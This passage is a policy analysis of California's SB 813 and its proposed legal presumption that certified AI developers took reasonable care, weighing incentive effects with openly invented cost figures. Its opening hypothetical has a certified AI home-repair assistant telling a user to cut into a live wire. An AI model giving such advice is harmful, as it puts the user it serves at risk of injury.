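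Suppose a certified AI home-repair assistant tells a user to cut into a live wire, and she sues the developer for negligence. She must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The developer produces its certificate, and the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care. She might rebut that presumption with internal messages showing that engineers knew about the fault, or with evidence that the company had misled the certifier.

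The presumption would have given the certificate official weight, even though a plaintiff would have had to prove carelessness anyway. A judge could more easily have dismissed a case that lacked specific evidence of a mistake. Finding such evidence often requires experts and months of searching through company documents, and many people with modest injuries would not have found a lawyer willing to pay for that. The presumption would have helped developers less against claims that a product was defective, because California law can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

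The threat of losing the certificate would have worked as a sanction. Once the organisation decertified the assistant, the developer would have lost the presumption in later injury claims, without any official having to sue or calculate a fine. However, the cut-off date could have been unfair to victims. If the organisation had decertified the assistant on 1 June because of the wiring fault, a user hurt by that fault on 31 May would have faced the presumption, but one hurt by it on 2 June would not.

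Fathom was the main supporter. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* in October 2025 that certified companies would meet a "heightened standard of care" in return for protection from some legal risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, helped develop the idea. Freedman already expected the type of protection to change in the next version, and amendments in January 2026 deleted the presumption. The bill summaries record the deletion but give no reason for it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected to a later version that had no presumption, so their objections don't explain the deletion either.

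The presumption could give companies a financial reason to join a voluntary scheme. Suppose a developer's product causes $40 million of injuries a year, and victims recover half of that in court. Certification would cost $4 million a year, including new safeguards that prevent $6 million of injuries. The developer would save only $3 million in claims, so it would not volunteer. If the presumption also halved the remaining $17 million in claims, the developer would save another $8.5 million and would join.

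The case against the presumption is that a certified company has less reason to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose the same developer discovers another safeguard, which costs $2 million and would prevent a further $6 million of injuries. Without the presumption, the safeguard would save the developer $3 million in claims, so the developer would install it. With the presumption, victims recover only a quarter of their losses, so the safeguard would save the developer $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, and the developer would leave it out. On these invented figures the presumption does more harm than good, because the safeguard it discourages prevents as many injuries as certification does, at half the cost.

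The result would be better if the certifying organisation soon added the new safeguard to its requirements. How often the standard changes therefore matters a great deal, and an organisation whose clients can leave for an easier certifier may be slow to raise it. A rebuttable presumption also does less damage than full immunity, because a developer that knowingly ignored a cheap safeguard could still lose in court. Michigan went further in 1995 and gave drug companies almost complete protection from injury lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs, then repealed the law in 2023.

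Legal protection is easier to justify for catastrophes than for everyday injuries. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of lawsuits already gives it too little reason to prevent one, and a presumption would weaken that threat only slightly. Developers can usually pay for everyday injuries, so lawsuits give them a real incentive to improve. SB 813 would have covered both. A narrower version could have withheld the presumption for any danger the developer knew about but had not reported to the certifier, giving developers a reason to disclose new problems promptly.
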